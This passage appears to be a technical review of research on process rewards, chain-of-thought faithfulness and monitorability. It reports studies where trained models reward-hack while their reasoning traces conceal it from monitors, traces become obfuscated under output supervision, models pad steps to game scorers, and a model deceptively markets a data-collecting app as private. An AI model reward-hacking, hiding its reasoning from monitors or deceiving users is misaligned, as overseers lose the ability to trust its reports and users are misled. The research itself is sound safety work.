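Uesato and colleagues found that models sometimes reached right answers in mathematics through wrong steps. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) examines the same problem in models that answer questions from supplied text. People checked every step of 437 traces against the text. Of the traces with at least one unsupported step, 49.5% still reached the right answer. This share may differ in ordinary use, because Pham and colleagues chose traces that language-model judges disagreed about.

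They also trained Qwen3 models with GRPO, using either an outcome reward or a hybrid reward that added the scores of a process reward model. The table shows the share of steps that the text supported, averaged over two language-model judges.

| Model size (parameters) | Before training | Outcome reward | Hybrid reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 68.0% | 64.2% | 74.4% |
| 4 billion | 75.8% | 76.7% | 77.5% |
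| 8 billion | 78.4% | 76.8% | 79.5% |

For the smallest model, the outcome reward improved the answers but made the steps worse, while the hybrid reward improved both. The larger models gained less. The hybrid reward also raised the F1 score for answers by 0.4 to 3.3 points compared with the outcome reward. One of the two judges had helped label the process reward model's training data, so it may share some of that model's mistakes.

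Pham and colleagues measured "context faithfulness", their term for whether the supplied text supports each step. They distinguish it from faithfulness in the usual sense, because a model could cite a document correctly at every step after settling on its answer in some other way.

Two other methods, both called FaithRL, also use "faithful" to describe sound steps. *FaithRL* (2026) gives less credit to steps that do not validly support the result, and *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) uses a process reward model to score each sentence of a trace. If either method succeeded, traces would contain fewer unsupported steps, but this would not show that a trace explains the model's decision.

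### Traces that a weaker reader can use

Rewarding correct steps does not necessarily make a trace legible either. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave weaker models progressively longer openings of a stronger model's trace and recorded whether they could finish the problem from each one. A trace scored well if the weaker models often succeeded.

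The most accurate of the 12 models tested, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked 11th for legibility. The overall correlation between accuracy and legibility was −0.39, although Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third for accuracy and first for legibility. The scores of a process reward model for mathematics had almost no correlation with legibility (0.02 across all traces and −0.05 on problems that every model solved). There is therefore little reason to expect training on such scores to produce traces that a weaker reader can use.

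Legibility helped weak monitors check mathematics. When a model's traces were more legible, a larger share of the solutions the monitor flagged were wrong. On graduate-level science questions, this advantage disappeared after Roytburg and colleagues accounted for trace length, probably because the monitors did not know enough science to check the facts. All the readers in these tests were language models, and the monitors were looking for wrong answers, not misbehaviour.

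### When training rewards only the output

Developers who leave reasoning unrewarded hope that it will stay informative. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, tested whether a monitor could detect reward hacking from the trace when training had rewarded only the output. They used three models with 20 to 120 billion parameters and three tasks, each with a true reward that matched the instructions and a misspecified reward that favoured something else:

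- In the length task, the prompt set a word limit. The true reward was for staying within it, and the misspecified reward was for exceeding it.
- In the judging task, the model divided a score between two responses that people had liked equally, one by Gemini and one by Claude. The true reward favoured an even split, and the misspecified reward favoured giving Gemini 90%.
- In the coding task, the true reward required a program to pass every test. The misspecified reward required it to pass at least one test and fail at least one.

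Yan and Hewitt trained each model on each reward, with the same prompts, and averaged the results over three runs. The models trained on misspecified rewards, which they call misaligned, hacked in 87% of cases on average, compared with 5% for the controls. A monitor that saw the intended goal, the prompt and the trace, but not the output, flagged only 18% of the hacks.

In the length task, the misaligned models mostly reasoned about staying within the limit and then wrote up to three times as many words. In some coding runs, the trace shrank to phrases such as "Output code". Yan and Hewitt explain that the models reason mainly about the prompt's instructions while learning to produce the output that earns reward. A more capable monitor was only slightly better overall and no better on the judging task, where a preference for Gemini rarely appeared in the traces.

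The prompts in these tasks contradicted the misspecified rewards, which might have caused the mismatch between trace and output. To check, Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt in the length task. Two of the three models became even harder to monitor. The third became easier to monitor because it listed more topics to cover, from which the monitor could infer that a long response would follow.

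The 18% figure is not an estimate of how many hacks a monitor would catch in a commercial model, because a reward that is wrong on every attempt is an extreme case. But the traces failed to reveal most of the hacks even though nothing in this training scored the reasoning, unlike in the runs where developers graded it by accident. Leaving reasoning unrewarded avoids one source of pressure on it, but is not enough to keep it informative.

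Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, found that reasoning traces became less informative during training. They trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen models on three tasks with flawed checks. The programming check ran only two tests, both visible to the model. The mathematics check accepted the right answer or any negative number. In the third task, the model translated theorems into Lean, a language for formal proofs, and the check required only that the result compile.

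On the mathematics and Lean tasks, a monitor reading the traces became much less accurate even when the reward depended only on the output. The models wrote legible, apparently genuine reasoning with correct intermediate steps, then gave an output that exploited the flaw, so the traces were not monitorable.

### How a reward on outputs reaches the trace

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (ICLR 2026) describes two ways checking outputs can make traces less informative, even if the checker has no access to the traces.

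A model that learns to produce safe-looking outputs may generalise and start to write safe-looking traces as well, because the same model writes both.

The other arises because a model writes its output after its trace, so the trace affects the output. Suppose outputs pass the check 80% of the time after a safe-looking trace and 40% of the time after a more candid one. If the model initially writes both kinds of trace equally often, two-thirds of the rewarded attempts will have a safe-looking trace. GRPO reinforces every token of a rewarded attempt, so safe-looking traces become more common.

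The paper introduces a mitigation for each mechanism. These mitigations achieved a better combination of monitorability and task performance than regular training, so developers may not have to give up one for the other.

### Teaching a model to state what the reward favours

Yan and Hewitt tried to make hacks visible without knowing in advance what was wrong with the reward. Their method, *reward description training*, has four steps:

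1. The developer trains the model on the reward as it stands and regularly saves its outputs to a fixed set of prompts, along with the rewards they earned.
2. A separate language model compares outputs that earned different rewards and writes eight possible descriptions of what the reward favours.
3. The developer puts each description in the prompt of the original, untrained model and keeps the one that raises its reward the most.
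4. Training starts again from the original model, with the description added to the prompt in half of the attempts. The update treats every attempt as if the description had not been there, so the model learns to state the goal in its trace when it sees an ordinary prompt.

The prompt includes the description in only half of the attempts because nearly every trace mentions it when it is there. If every prompt included it, high-reward and low-reward attempts would both mention it, so the agent would not learn to favour mentioning it.

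The descriptions were often blunt. One for the judging task stated that the reward favoured Gemini's response "regardless of response quality". After this training, the monitor flagged 85% of the hacks on average, up from 18%.

Yan and Hewitt summarise monitorability with two scores from 0 to 1. The *intervention score* is higher when a monitor flags hacks and clears attempts that are not hacks. The *reward-intent score* is higher when the monitor correctly identifies which reward a model was trained on, whether or not the particular attempt was a hack. The table shows the results averaged over the three models.

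| Task | Hack rate, before and after | Intervention score, before and after | Reward-intent score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 100%, 78% | 0.21, 0.47 | 0.32, 0.68 |
| Judging | 98%, 100% | 0.02, 0.38 | 0.02, 0.27 |
| Coding | 62%, 60% | 0.16, 0.25 | 0.17, 0.82 |
| Average | 87%, 79% | 0.13, 0.37 | 0.17, 0.59 |

"Before" refers to ordinary training on the misspecified reward. The average gains are 0.24 and 0.42, or 24 and 42 points out of 100.

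The two scores differ so much on coding mostly because Yan and Hewitt don't count a program that fails every test as a hack. If a model writes in its trace that it will produce a faulty program and the program then fails every test, a monitor that flags it loses points on the intervention score but gains points on the reward-intent score. On the judging task, however, the training caused real false alarms. The control models learned to write that they should score the responses equally whatever their quality, and the monitor wrongly flagged this as hacking.

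The models still hacked in 79% of cases, so the main effect was to make hacking visible rather than prevent it. A developer could read the descriptions and correct the reward before training again, which might be more useful than having a model that hacks openly.

Yan and Hewitt also gave the original model traces from the misaligned models and had it write the output. In the length task, it exceeded the word limit about as often with traces from ordinary training as with traces from description training. The ordinary traces therefore contained what led the model to write too much, such as a long list of topics, but the monitor usually failed to recognise it.

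### How precise the monitorability score is

The intervention score adjusts for hacks that would have happened anyway. If a misaligned model hacks in 60% of attempts and the control in 15%, the misspecified reward accounts for at least 45 of every 60 hacks, or 75%. If the monitor flags 30% of all the misaligned model's hacks, that counts as detecting 0.30/0.75, or 40%, of the hacks the reward caused.

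Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Learning to Be Monitored* that this figure is an upper bound. It assumes that the reward caused every hack the monitor flagged. In the worst case, the monitor flagged all the hacks that would have happened anyway, which are 25% of the total. Since it flagged 30% of all hacks, only 5 percentage points would come from the 75% that the reward caused, a detection rate of about 7%. The true rate could be anywhere from 7% to 40%.

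Fu and colleagues derived the bounds for experiments that change a model's prompt, but the same arithmetic applies to changes in its training. In Yan and Hewitt's length and judging tasks, the controls never hacked, so the two bounds are equal and the detection rate is exact apart from sampling error. On coding, where the controls hacked in 11% to 15% of cases, the score may be too high.

### Rewarding traces for being informative

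Anwar and colleagues tested a more general remedy, which rewards traces that help predict the output. This reward has the same basic form as the one in *Monitorability Is Trainable*. Its average over many attempts estimates the *mutual information* between trace and output, which measures how much the trace reveals about the output beyond what the prompt does.

A monitor needs information about one particular property of the output, such as whether it is a hack. Anwar and colleagues showed that

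information about the output = information about the property + other information about the output

A trace might reveal exactly which variable names a program will use, but not whether the program cheats. It would be highly informative in general and useless to the monitor. Information about the property also limits how much any monitor can gain from reading the trace:

gain in accuracy over reading only the prompt ≤ √(2 × information about the property)

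If a trace contains 0.02 nats of information about hacking, reading it can raise a monitor's accuracy by at most 20 percentage points. Even when the information is there, a monitor may fail to interpret it.

Anwar and colleagues compared three rewards. The first depended only on the flawed check, the second also rewarded traces that looked honest to a monitor, and the third combined both with the mutual-information term. A language model rated the final traces from 0 to 4 for coverage, which is how completely they set out the reasoning behind the answer.

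| Reward | Coverage, programming | Coverage, mathematics | Coverage, Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed check only | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| Check and monitor's approval | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
| Check, monitor's approval and mutual information | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

The same model rated legibility from 0 to 4, and the score was at least 3.9 in every case. The traces with a coverage of 0.81 had a perfect legibility score, so people could have followed them easily without learning much about how the model reached its answer.

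Coverage was not a reliable sign of monitorability either. On the mathematics task, rewarding the monitor's approval raised coverage from 2.13 to 3.27 and made the traces look more complete, but the traces were also more misleading, and the monitor became less accurate.

With the mutual-information term, the monitor stayed accurate on the programming and mathematics tasks. The model stopped hacking on the programming task and never started on the mathematics task. On Lean, it hacked less but did not stop, and the monitor did not stay as accurate. Mutual information was only weakly related to the monitor's accuracy on that task, which may be why the reward helped less.

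A model could try to raise this reward without explaining itself better. To test this, Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B on science questions and told it, in general or specific terms, how the reward worked. A judge found deliberate gaming in at most 1.1% of attempts. However, under the general hint, the share of traces stating the answer at least twice rose from 3.8% to 55.1%, and coverage fell from 3.81 to 3.52. The estimate of mutual information rose only slightly, from 0.051 to 0.064. Anwar and colleagues conclude that current models do not seem to game the reward, although they could in theory.

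### Rewarding admissions

Fu and colleagues trained models to disclose when something in the prompt had influenced them. In one example, the model has to market a privacy app that secretly collects user data, and is told that downloads may fall if it does not advertise privacy. Before training, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote in its trace that it had to refuse to deceive users for the sake of downloads, but it advertised the app's privacy anyway. After training, it still advertised privacy, but in its trace it connected the choice to the pressure for downloads. Three monitors had almost never flagged the original trace, but they flagged the new ones every time.

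Fu and colleagues used three training methods, including GRPO with a reward for disclosure. An attempt earned +4 if the output did what the added text encouraged and the trace gave that text as the reason, −2 if only one was true, and 0 if neither was.

Some of the training tasks encouraged deception or deliberately wrong answers. On these tasks, the model could earn +4 for deceiving and disclosing it, but 0 for an honest answer that ignored the pressure. When a group of sampled answers contains both, GRPO can reinforce the deception and discourage the honest answer. A developer using this reward would need to keep the model from learning the bad behaviour along with the disclosure.

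The other two methods train the model to imitate a copy of itself instead of using this reward. The copy has extra guidance on explaining the role of the added text, including when it rejects or ignores that text.

Monitorability improved in all 27 combinations of three models, three methods and three monitors. It improved in 26 when Fu and colleagues used their lower bound for detection instead of the upper one. The gains on the standard measure ranged from almost nothing to 30.5 points out of 100, and results on some individual tasks got worse. Fu and colleagues state that these results do not establish that the traces are more faithful. They tested only whether traces reveal the influence of something in the prompt, so the training might not help reveal a hack the model learned from its reward.

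### Training for faithfulness

To train for faithfulness itself, researchers need a way to measure it, but nobody can directly observe the reasoning that a trace should reflect. They use indirect tests instead. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, compared six:

- Four tests alter the trace. The researchers cut it short, insert a mistake, replace it with meaningless symbols or paraphrase it. If the answer depended on the trace, the first three changes should affect the answer, but a paraphrase should not.
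- One test compares how much each part of the question contributed to the trace and to the answer.
- One test makes the model unlearn the knowledge in a step of the trace and checks whether its answer changes.

For each question, Sun and colleagues sampled several traces, scored them on one test and trained the model to prefer the highest-scoring trace to the lowest. In a variant, they trained the model to imitate the highest-scoring trace instead. They then measured the trained model on all six tests. They used three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of multiple-choice questions, with each test except the one about the question's contribution as a training target.

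Training on the unlearning test carried over best to the other measures, improving them in 47 of 55 comparisons. Training on one of the four tests that alter the trace improved the unlearning measure in 40 of 48 comparisons, but improved results on the other three trace-altering tests in only 96 of 144. Some tests conflicted with each other. For example, training a model to respond to inserted mistakes worsened its score on the paraphrasing test in 8 of 12 cases, perhaps because it became more sensitive to changes that should not matter.

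Preference training improved the measures only slightly, by an average of 0.02 on scales that run from −1 to 1 or from 0 to 1. Accuracy rose by 6.3 percentage points on the easier set of questions and stayed about the same on the harder one.

Sun and colleagues emphasise that there is no gold-standard measure of faithfulness and that they did not try to validate the six tests. Anyone who claims that training made a model more faithful should therefore name the test they used. The tests are too slow to use as rewards during reinforcement learning, and Sun and colleagues did not apply them to agents that use tools.

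### Scoring the model's internal states

A reward based on text depends only on what the model writes. *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think* (Han, Shan and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is a basic limitation, because different internal processes can produce identical text and so receive the same reward. The paper calls this "textual reward aliasing".

The proof concerns attention, the operation by which a language model combines information from different tokens. For each token, an attention layer calculates a weighted average of values from the text so far. Suppose three tokens have the values 1, 2 and 3. The average is 2 if all the weight is on the middle token, and also if the weight is split equally between the other two. Real values are lists of numbers, but different weights can still give the same average when there are more tokens than numbers in each list. The layer's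 result is then the same, so it may be impossible to tell from the text which weights the model used.

The proof shows that text is an incomplete record of the computation, but not that the missing part matters for safety. In the example, both sets of weights pass exactly the same result to the rest of the model, so the difference between them may be harmless.

Han and colleagues built the Attention Process Reward Model, a small network with 46 million parameters that takes the policy's attention weights and internal activations as input. Despite its name, it gives each attempt a single score instead of scoring the steps separately. It learns to score attempts with right answers above attempts with wrong ones, and an attempt's real attention weights above a scrambled version. During reinforcement learning, the trainer multiplies the difference between each attempt's score and the group average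 by a weight, then adds the result to the attempt's usual advantage.

Across five combinations of policy and training algorithm, this raised the share of mathematics problems solved at least once in eight attempts by an average of 2.88 percentage points. Average accuracy on a single attempt rose less, by 0.2 to 1.4 points. Even among attempts with right answers, the scores had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.40 with a language model's ratings of reasoning quality, so they contained some information that the final answer did not.

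Han and colleagues did not test whether the policy's traces became more faithful or easier to monitor. Their scorer learned which internal patterns go with right answers, and a model that reaches a right answer dishonestly might show the same patterns. The score also comes with no text for an overseer to read, so it does not explain what the agent is doing.

Using internal states as a reward also changes them. Han and colleagues had to keep retraining their scorer because the policy's attention patterns shifted during training. Giving the score too much weight left the outcome reward with too little influence. When they raised the weight from 0.3 to 0.5, the gain in average accuracy disappeared on two of the three test sets.

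As with reasoning traces, developers who train on such scores can rely less on similar scorers to check the finished model.

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, avoid part of this problem by reading the internal states of a model other than the one being trained. They trained Google's Gemma 3 (12 billion parameters) to retract or correct its own false claims. They scored each retraction or correction by running the text through a frozen copy of the original model and reading that copy's activations with small classifiers called probes. This cost about a ninetieth as much as using the more powerful grader that had labelled the probes' training data.

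The complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. It still relied on probes after training to find doubtful claims and to choose the best of 32 corrections. Only 10 of the 58 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims before any correction.

The probes read a frozen copy, so the policy cannot raise its reward by changing its internal states unless it also changes what it writes. But this makes the probes' scores depend only on the policy's text. If two different processes in the policy produce the same words, the probes will give them the same score. Prasad and colleagues therefore protect their scorer but lose the direct view of the policy that Han and colleagues wanted.

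## How process rewards are gamed or set wrongly, and the proposed repairs

Developers add process rewards to steer an agent towards good results, but the extra reward can let the agent earn more by doing something else. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) describe a simulated cyclist that Randløv and Alstrøm trained in 1998. They rewarded the cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles around its starting point. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a similar problem with a robot footballer, whose rewards for reaching the ball can add up to more than the reward for scoring.

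### Step rewards that cannot change the best policy

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in the paper that Klassen's slides explain, worked out which extra rewards avoid this. Their method, *potential-based shaping*, gives every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential. The potential can be any guess at how promising the situation is. The extra reward for moving from situation s to situation s′ is

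F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount on later rewards. They proved that any policy that is best with this extra reward is also best without it, and the reverse.

The reason is easiest to see with γ = 1. Over an attempt that passes through situations s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the extra rewards add up to

(Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … + (Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)) = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last potentials remain. In a loop these two are equal and cancel, so the agent gains no net reward from it.

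Klassen illustrates this with a cyclist on a short track, where each move is worth −1 and reaching the goal is worth 100. If every move towards the goal earns a bonus of 3, a move forward is worth +2 and a move back −1. Each trip forward and back then earns 1, and the cyclist can repeat it forever. If the bonus instead comes from potentials that rise by 3 with each position closer to the goal, a move forward is still worth +2, but a move back is worth −4. The round trip is then worth −2, the same as with no bonus.

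The potential also has to be the same wherever an attempt can end, and designers usually set it to zero there. Otherwise an agent could gain reward by stopping somewhere that only looks promising. With a final potential of zero, an agent that collects 0.6 for apparent progress loses 0.6 at the end, whether or not it succeeded.

Under GRPO, a hybrid reward that adds potential-based terms into one total per attempt would train the policy exactly as the outcome reward does. All the attempts in a group start from the same task, so the terms add the same amount, −Φ(s₀), to each total, and GRPO removes it by subtracting the group mean. The terms can help only if training credits each step separately. The rewards from step t onward then add up to the outcome minus Φ(s_t), which measures how much better the attempt turned out than it looked at that point.

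Wiewiora (2011) proved a related result for algorithms that estimate each action's value. A learner that receives potential-based rewards makes the same updates as one that receives no extra rewards but starts with the potentials as its initial estimates. The choice of potential can speed up or slow down learning, but it doesn't change the goal. A natural choice is the agent's chance of success, which makes the step reward the change in that chance. Jia and colleagues proved that this reward is safe. According to *Reward Shaping*, Devlin and Kudenko extended the guarantee in 2012 to potentials that change over time.

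*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that any other kind of added reward can make an inferior policy the best one in some environment. A designer who uses such a reward therefore needs to know something about the environment.

The guarantee does not help when a developer wants step rewards to change the best policy. If an agent earns the same outcome reward whether or not it authenticates a caller, potential-based rewards cannot teach it to authenticate. Enforcing a rule regardless of the outcome requires a penalty that later step rewards do not cancel.

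### When other step rewards still select the best action

Most process rewards are not potential-based. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, give the exact condition under which maximising them still maximises the outcome. For each point in a task and each action available there, they define two values:

- The process value is the most process reward the agent can expect from that point on if it takes the action.
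- The outcome value is the best final result the agent can expect if it takes the action.

The condition is that, at every point, every action with the highest process value also has the highest outcome value. Suppose an agent can answer now, search again or ask the user, with outcome values of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.70. Process values of 5, 9 and 2 satisfy the condition, although they are on a different scale and wrongly rank answering now above asking the user. Process values of 9, 9 and 2 violate it, because the agent could maximise its process reward by answering too soon.

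Wu and colleagues also show that when the two values are on the same scale, errors in the process values do not affect which action is chosen if they are smaller than half the best action's lead over every worse one. In the example, searching again leads by 0.05, so errors below 0.025 cannot change the choice.

They tested the condition on an artificial task whose best policy they could calculate. The agent has to guess a hidden value, and before guessing it can use tools that return noisy clues, with a penalty for each use. Models trained on the outcome reward came close to the best policy. Models trained on a reward for the immediate gain in certainty, minus the tool penalty, came close to a known short-sighted strategy based only on the next clue. Models trained with potential-based rewards stayed close to the best policy, even though their step rewards differed from the outcome reward.

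Wu and colleagues then increased the credit each tool call received for later gains in certainty. When a gain one step later counted half as much as an immediate one, the models still behaved more like the short-sighted strategy. With a weight of 0.7 they were closer to the best policy, and with 0.95 the condition held in every situation tested. The contrast between outcome training and short-sighted step rewards also appeared in a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that read descriptions of the tools. The tasks were small and used hand-written scorers, and Wu and colleagues do not claim that the results carry over to learned scorers or open-ended agents.

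This conflicts with MONA, which gives an action no credit for what happens later and relies on the overseer's foresight instead. A judge who rewards only visible progress will therefore train a short-sighted agent.

### Three separate failures

When a process reward trains the wrong behaviour, the cause may be any of the following:

- A *flawed scorer* gives high scores to bad steps or low scores to good ones.
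- In a *bad combination*, the individual scores are right, but the way training adds, averages or normalises them favours the wrong behaviour.
- A *wrong rule* rewards something the developer should not have asked for, and the scorer applies it correctly. A tool-call penalty set at the wrong price is an example.

If step scores are combined badly, a policy can raise its reward by padding its solution, even when the scorer makes no errors. Suppose a solution has three steps with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, so its average is 0.70. The policy adds six filler steps that restate known facts, and each scores 0.95 because it contains no mistake. The average rises to 0.87, but the weak step is still there and the reasoning is no better. The table shows the results of combining the same scores in other ways.

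| Combination | Three original steps | With six filler steps |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Sum | 2.10 | 7.80 |
| Product | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Summing step scores encourages padding even more than averaging them. Multiplying them discourages padding but also penalises useful extra steps, such as checking an answer, whenever their scores are below 1. Using the minimum score is immune to this padding, but the reward then depends only on the weakest step. Rewarding each step for the change it makes in the chance of success would give the filler nothing, since restating a fact doesn't change that chance.

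### What happened in training

Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, measured the effect of adding averaged step scores to the outcome reward. They trained three models on mathematics with GRPO and scored the steps with a 7-billion-parameter process reward model. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests. The last column shows results for PROF, their proposed repair, using the better of its two versions for each model.

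| Policy | Outcome reward only | With averaged step scores added | PROF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 49.9% | 47.3% | 51.7% |
| Llama, 3 billion | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% |

Adding the step scores lowered accuracy for all three models. Responses grew uncontrollably longer, and the policy's choices lost almost all their variety. Ye and colleagues conclude that the policy had learned to write verbose, repetitive steps to raise its average score.

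The step scores had a weight of 0.8, which is too low for a wrong answer to outrank a right one if scores run from 0 to 1. Keeping the weight this low therefore does not prevent padding, because the step scores still determine which of two right attempts, or two wrong ones, gets the higher reward. A flawed scorer probably also contributed. It had learned from text by Qwen models, and the loss was by far the largest for Llama, which writes differently.

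*PRPO* reports a better result from almost the same combination. Adding averaged step scores raised accuracy on the MATH problems from 61.2% to 64.0% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 69.8% to 71.0% for a 7-billion-parameter one. These runs penalized responses over 1,024 tokens and stopped early, which may have limited padding. But on the harder AIME 2024 problems, the larger model found the right answer to 38%, averaged over budgets of 8 to 128 attempts, compared with 53% after training on outcomes alone.

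Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *PAPO*, removed the outcome reward altogether. A language model with 20 billion parameters judged each solution's reasoning as a whole, giving 0 for fatal flaws, 0.5 for minor ones and 1 for fully correct reasoning. A 7-billion-parameter policy trained only on these scores went through three phases:

1. For the first 300 training steps, accuracy on olympiad problems rose normally, to 44.0%.
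2. Over the next 300 steps, responses became much longer and accuracy stopped improving.
3. After that, accuracy fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps, while the reward reached its maximum.

By the end, the policy was writing memorised filler unrelated to the question, and the judge was giving it full marks. Averaging over steps cannot explain this collapse, because each solution had only one score, so the flaw was in the judge itself.

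Training on step scores alone can also have the opposite effect. As noted earlier, a policy in one of *PRPO*'s experiments ended up writing short, meaningless strings. *PRPO* suggests that below-average scores early in a solution cause this. Suppose ten early steps each have an advantage of −0.2 and the eleventh has an advantage of +1. The policy must write the first ten steps to reach the good one, but training pushes against them with a combined weight of 2. The opening becomes less probable, so the policy learns to stop sooner. *PRPO* presents this as a hypothesis and acknowledges that its proof is incomplete. If it is right, even perfectly accurate step scores can cause a collapse, because some necessary steps will always score below average.

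### Rewarding the signs of good work

*GRACE-DS* tests whether process rewards still track quality when an agent tries to maximise them. Tsymbalov, Epifanov and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE-DS*, built an environment where agents plan a data analysis, inspect the data, build a predictive model and submit it. The reward before penalties is

0.55 × performance + 0.15 × coverage of the plan + 0.30 × quality of the code and process

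Serious violations, such as training on the answers, reduce a step's reward to zero. The environment measures final quality separately, on test data the agent never sees. A score of 0 matches a simple baseline and 1 matches a strong reference model.

Agents that received ordinary instructions had an average reward of 0.600 and a quality score of 0.754. When Tsymbalov and colleagues told the agents to maximise the reward, it rose by only 0.003 and quality fell by 0.050. When they also disclosed the names of the criteria, the reward rose by 0.014 and quality fell by 0.039. In a harsher test, they told agents to treat the reward as their only goal and deliberately not solve the task. The reward fell by 0.027 and quality by 0.083, so the reward reflected some of the neglected work.

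These were changes to prompts, and training might produce better ways to exploit the reward. The results still show that quality can fall when a process reward rises slightly. Among attempts at the same task, the correlation between the reward and final quality averaged only about 0.3.

Tsymbalov and colleagues keep the exact checks secret so that the agent can't pass them without doing useful work. If the agent knew that one check looked for a command that counts missing values, it could run the command and then do nothing about the missing values. The check would still pass, because the agent had in fact run the command. Secrecy helps against an agent that would otherwise read the rules, but an agent trained with reinforcement learning can still learn by trial and error what a secret rule rewards. Tsymbalov and colleagues therefore use the reward as a signal of progress and rely on the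 hidden test to judge the final result.

### Using step scores to choose which attempts to train on

PROF, the method in *Beyond Correctness*, keeps step scores out of the reward and uses them to choose training examples:

1. The policy writes more attempts than training will use, for example 16 when training will use 8.
2. A program checks the answers, and a process reward model scores the steps. Each attempt's score is the average over its steps, with a penalty for having only one step or too many.
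3. The trainer separates right attempts from wrong ones and decides how many of each to keep, making the numbers as equal as possible.
4. It keeps the right attempts with the highest step scores. In one version it picks the wrong attempts at random, and in the other it keeps those with the lowest step scores.
5. GRPO trains on the chosen attempts using the outcome reward alone.

The aim is to discard answers that are correct only by luck. In one example, the model had to work out how many weighings it takes to find a counterfeit among four coins that should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams. It weighed the two lightest against the two heaviest, which could never balance, and drew conclusions from the result. Its final answer of two weighings was still correct.

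Claude classified 26% of the untrained 7-billion-parameter model's right answers as containing flawed reasoning. Discarding the half of the right answers with the lowest step scores removed 66% of the flawed ones. Discarding half at random would have removed 50%, so the scorer helped only a little. About 18% of the remaining answers would still have contained flawed reasoning.

After training with PROF, 6% of correct answers to test questions contained flawed reasoning, compared with 8% after training with ordinary GRPO. PROF was also about two percentage points more accurate than GRPO when both used the same computing power. With a much weaker scorer of 1.5 billion parameters, PROF still reached 51.0% on the five tests, while adding that scorer's averages to the reward gave 47.5%.

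PROF mainly repairs the bad combination, because a higher step score no longer earns more reward. It does not completely remove the incentive to pad. Padding a right attempt raises its average step score, so the trainer is more likely to keep and reinforce it. PROF therefore needs a limit on the number of steps. The filter also can't remove right attempts with bad reasoning when right attempts are scarce. If only 3 of 16 attempts are right and training uses 8, the trainer keeps all three. Ye and colleagues found it important to rank right and wrong attempts separately, because wrong attempts often contain many correct steps.

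### Comparing the reasoning of right answers only

PAPO gives reasoning scores a direct role in training but limits where they count. It adds a second term to GRPO's usual outcome advantage:

A_process = (reasoning score − mean score of the right attempts) ÷ standard deviation of scores among the right attempts

Wrong attempts have an A_process of zero, and so does a right attempt that is the only one in its group.

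Suppose four of eight attempts are right, two with flawless reasoning and two with minor flaws. The flawless attempts get +1 for the outcome and +1 for the reasoning, totalling +2. The slightly flawed ones get +1 and −1, totalling 0, and the wrong attempts get −1. If the trainer instead multiplied the outcome by the reasoning score and normalised once, the totals would be +1.51, +0.30 and −0.90. The gap between flawless and slightly flawed reasoning would shrink from 2 to 1.21, because the difference between right and wrong answers would take up most of the scale.

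In Tan and colleagues' experiments, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 46.3% on olympiad problems with the outcome reward, 46.7% with multiplied rewards and 51.3% with PAPO. Across five models and six tests, PAPO did better than the outcome reward alone in 28 of 30 comparisons, partly because the model can still learn when every attempt in a group is right. The share of attempts that provided no signal rose from about 40% to 69% during training with the outcome reward, but stayed near 44% with PAPO.

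The quality of the judge's scores also mattered. When Tan and colleagues replaced the scores with random numbers, accuracy fell below that of ordinary GRPO. Accuracy reached 47.0% and then fell to 40.5% when they rewarded right answers for length alone. The judge, which had access to a reference solution, gave the same score as the majority of three human graders for 95% of right answers.

PAPO fixes the bad combination and one consequence of a flawed scorer, since a long, wrong solution no longer earns reward for a high score from the judge. The judge's mistakes about right answers still affect training. Normalising can also exaggerate small flaws. If eight of 16 attempts are right and only one of those eight has a minor flaw, that attempt gets an A_process of −2.65 and a total of −1.65. Training would then discourage it more strongly than the wrong answers, which get −1. In the groups of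 eight that Tan and colleagues used, a right answer cannot be discouraged more strongly than the wrong ones in this way.

### Shifting step scores by the outcome

*PRPO* keeps a separate score for each part of a solution and shifts all of them up or down according to the final result. The trainer cuts the solution at up to five points where the policy was most uncertain about its next token, and a process reward model scores each segment. The advantage for every token in a segment is

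(segment score − 0.5) ÷ 0.289 + (outcome − mean outcome in the group)

The numbers 0.5 and 0.289 are the mean and standard deviation of scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. Outcomes are +1 or −1, apart from the length penalty.

Suppose half the attempts in the group are right, so the mean outcome is 0. A segment that scores 0.3 gets an advantage of +0.31 in a right attempt and −1.69 in a wrong one. A segment that scores 0.9 gets +2.38 in a right attempt and +0.38 in a wrong one. Training therefore no longer suppresses a mediocre but necessary step in a successful solution. *PRPO* attributed the collapse into short responses to that suppression.

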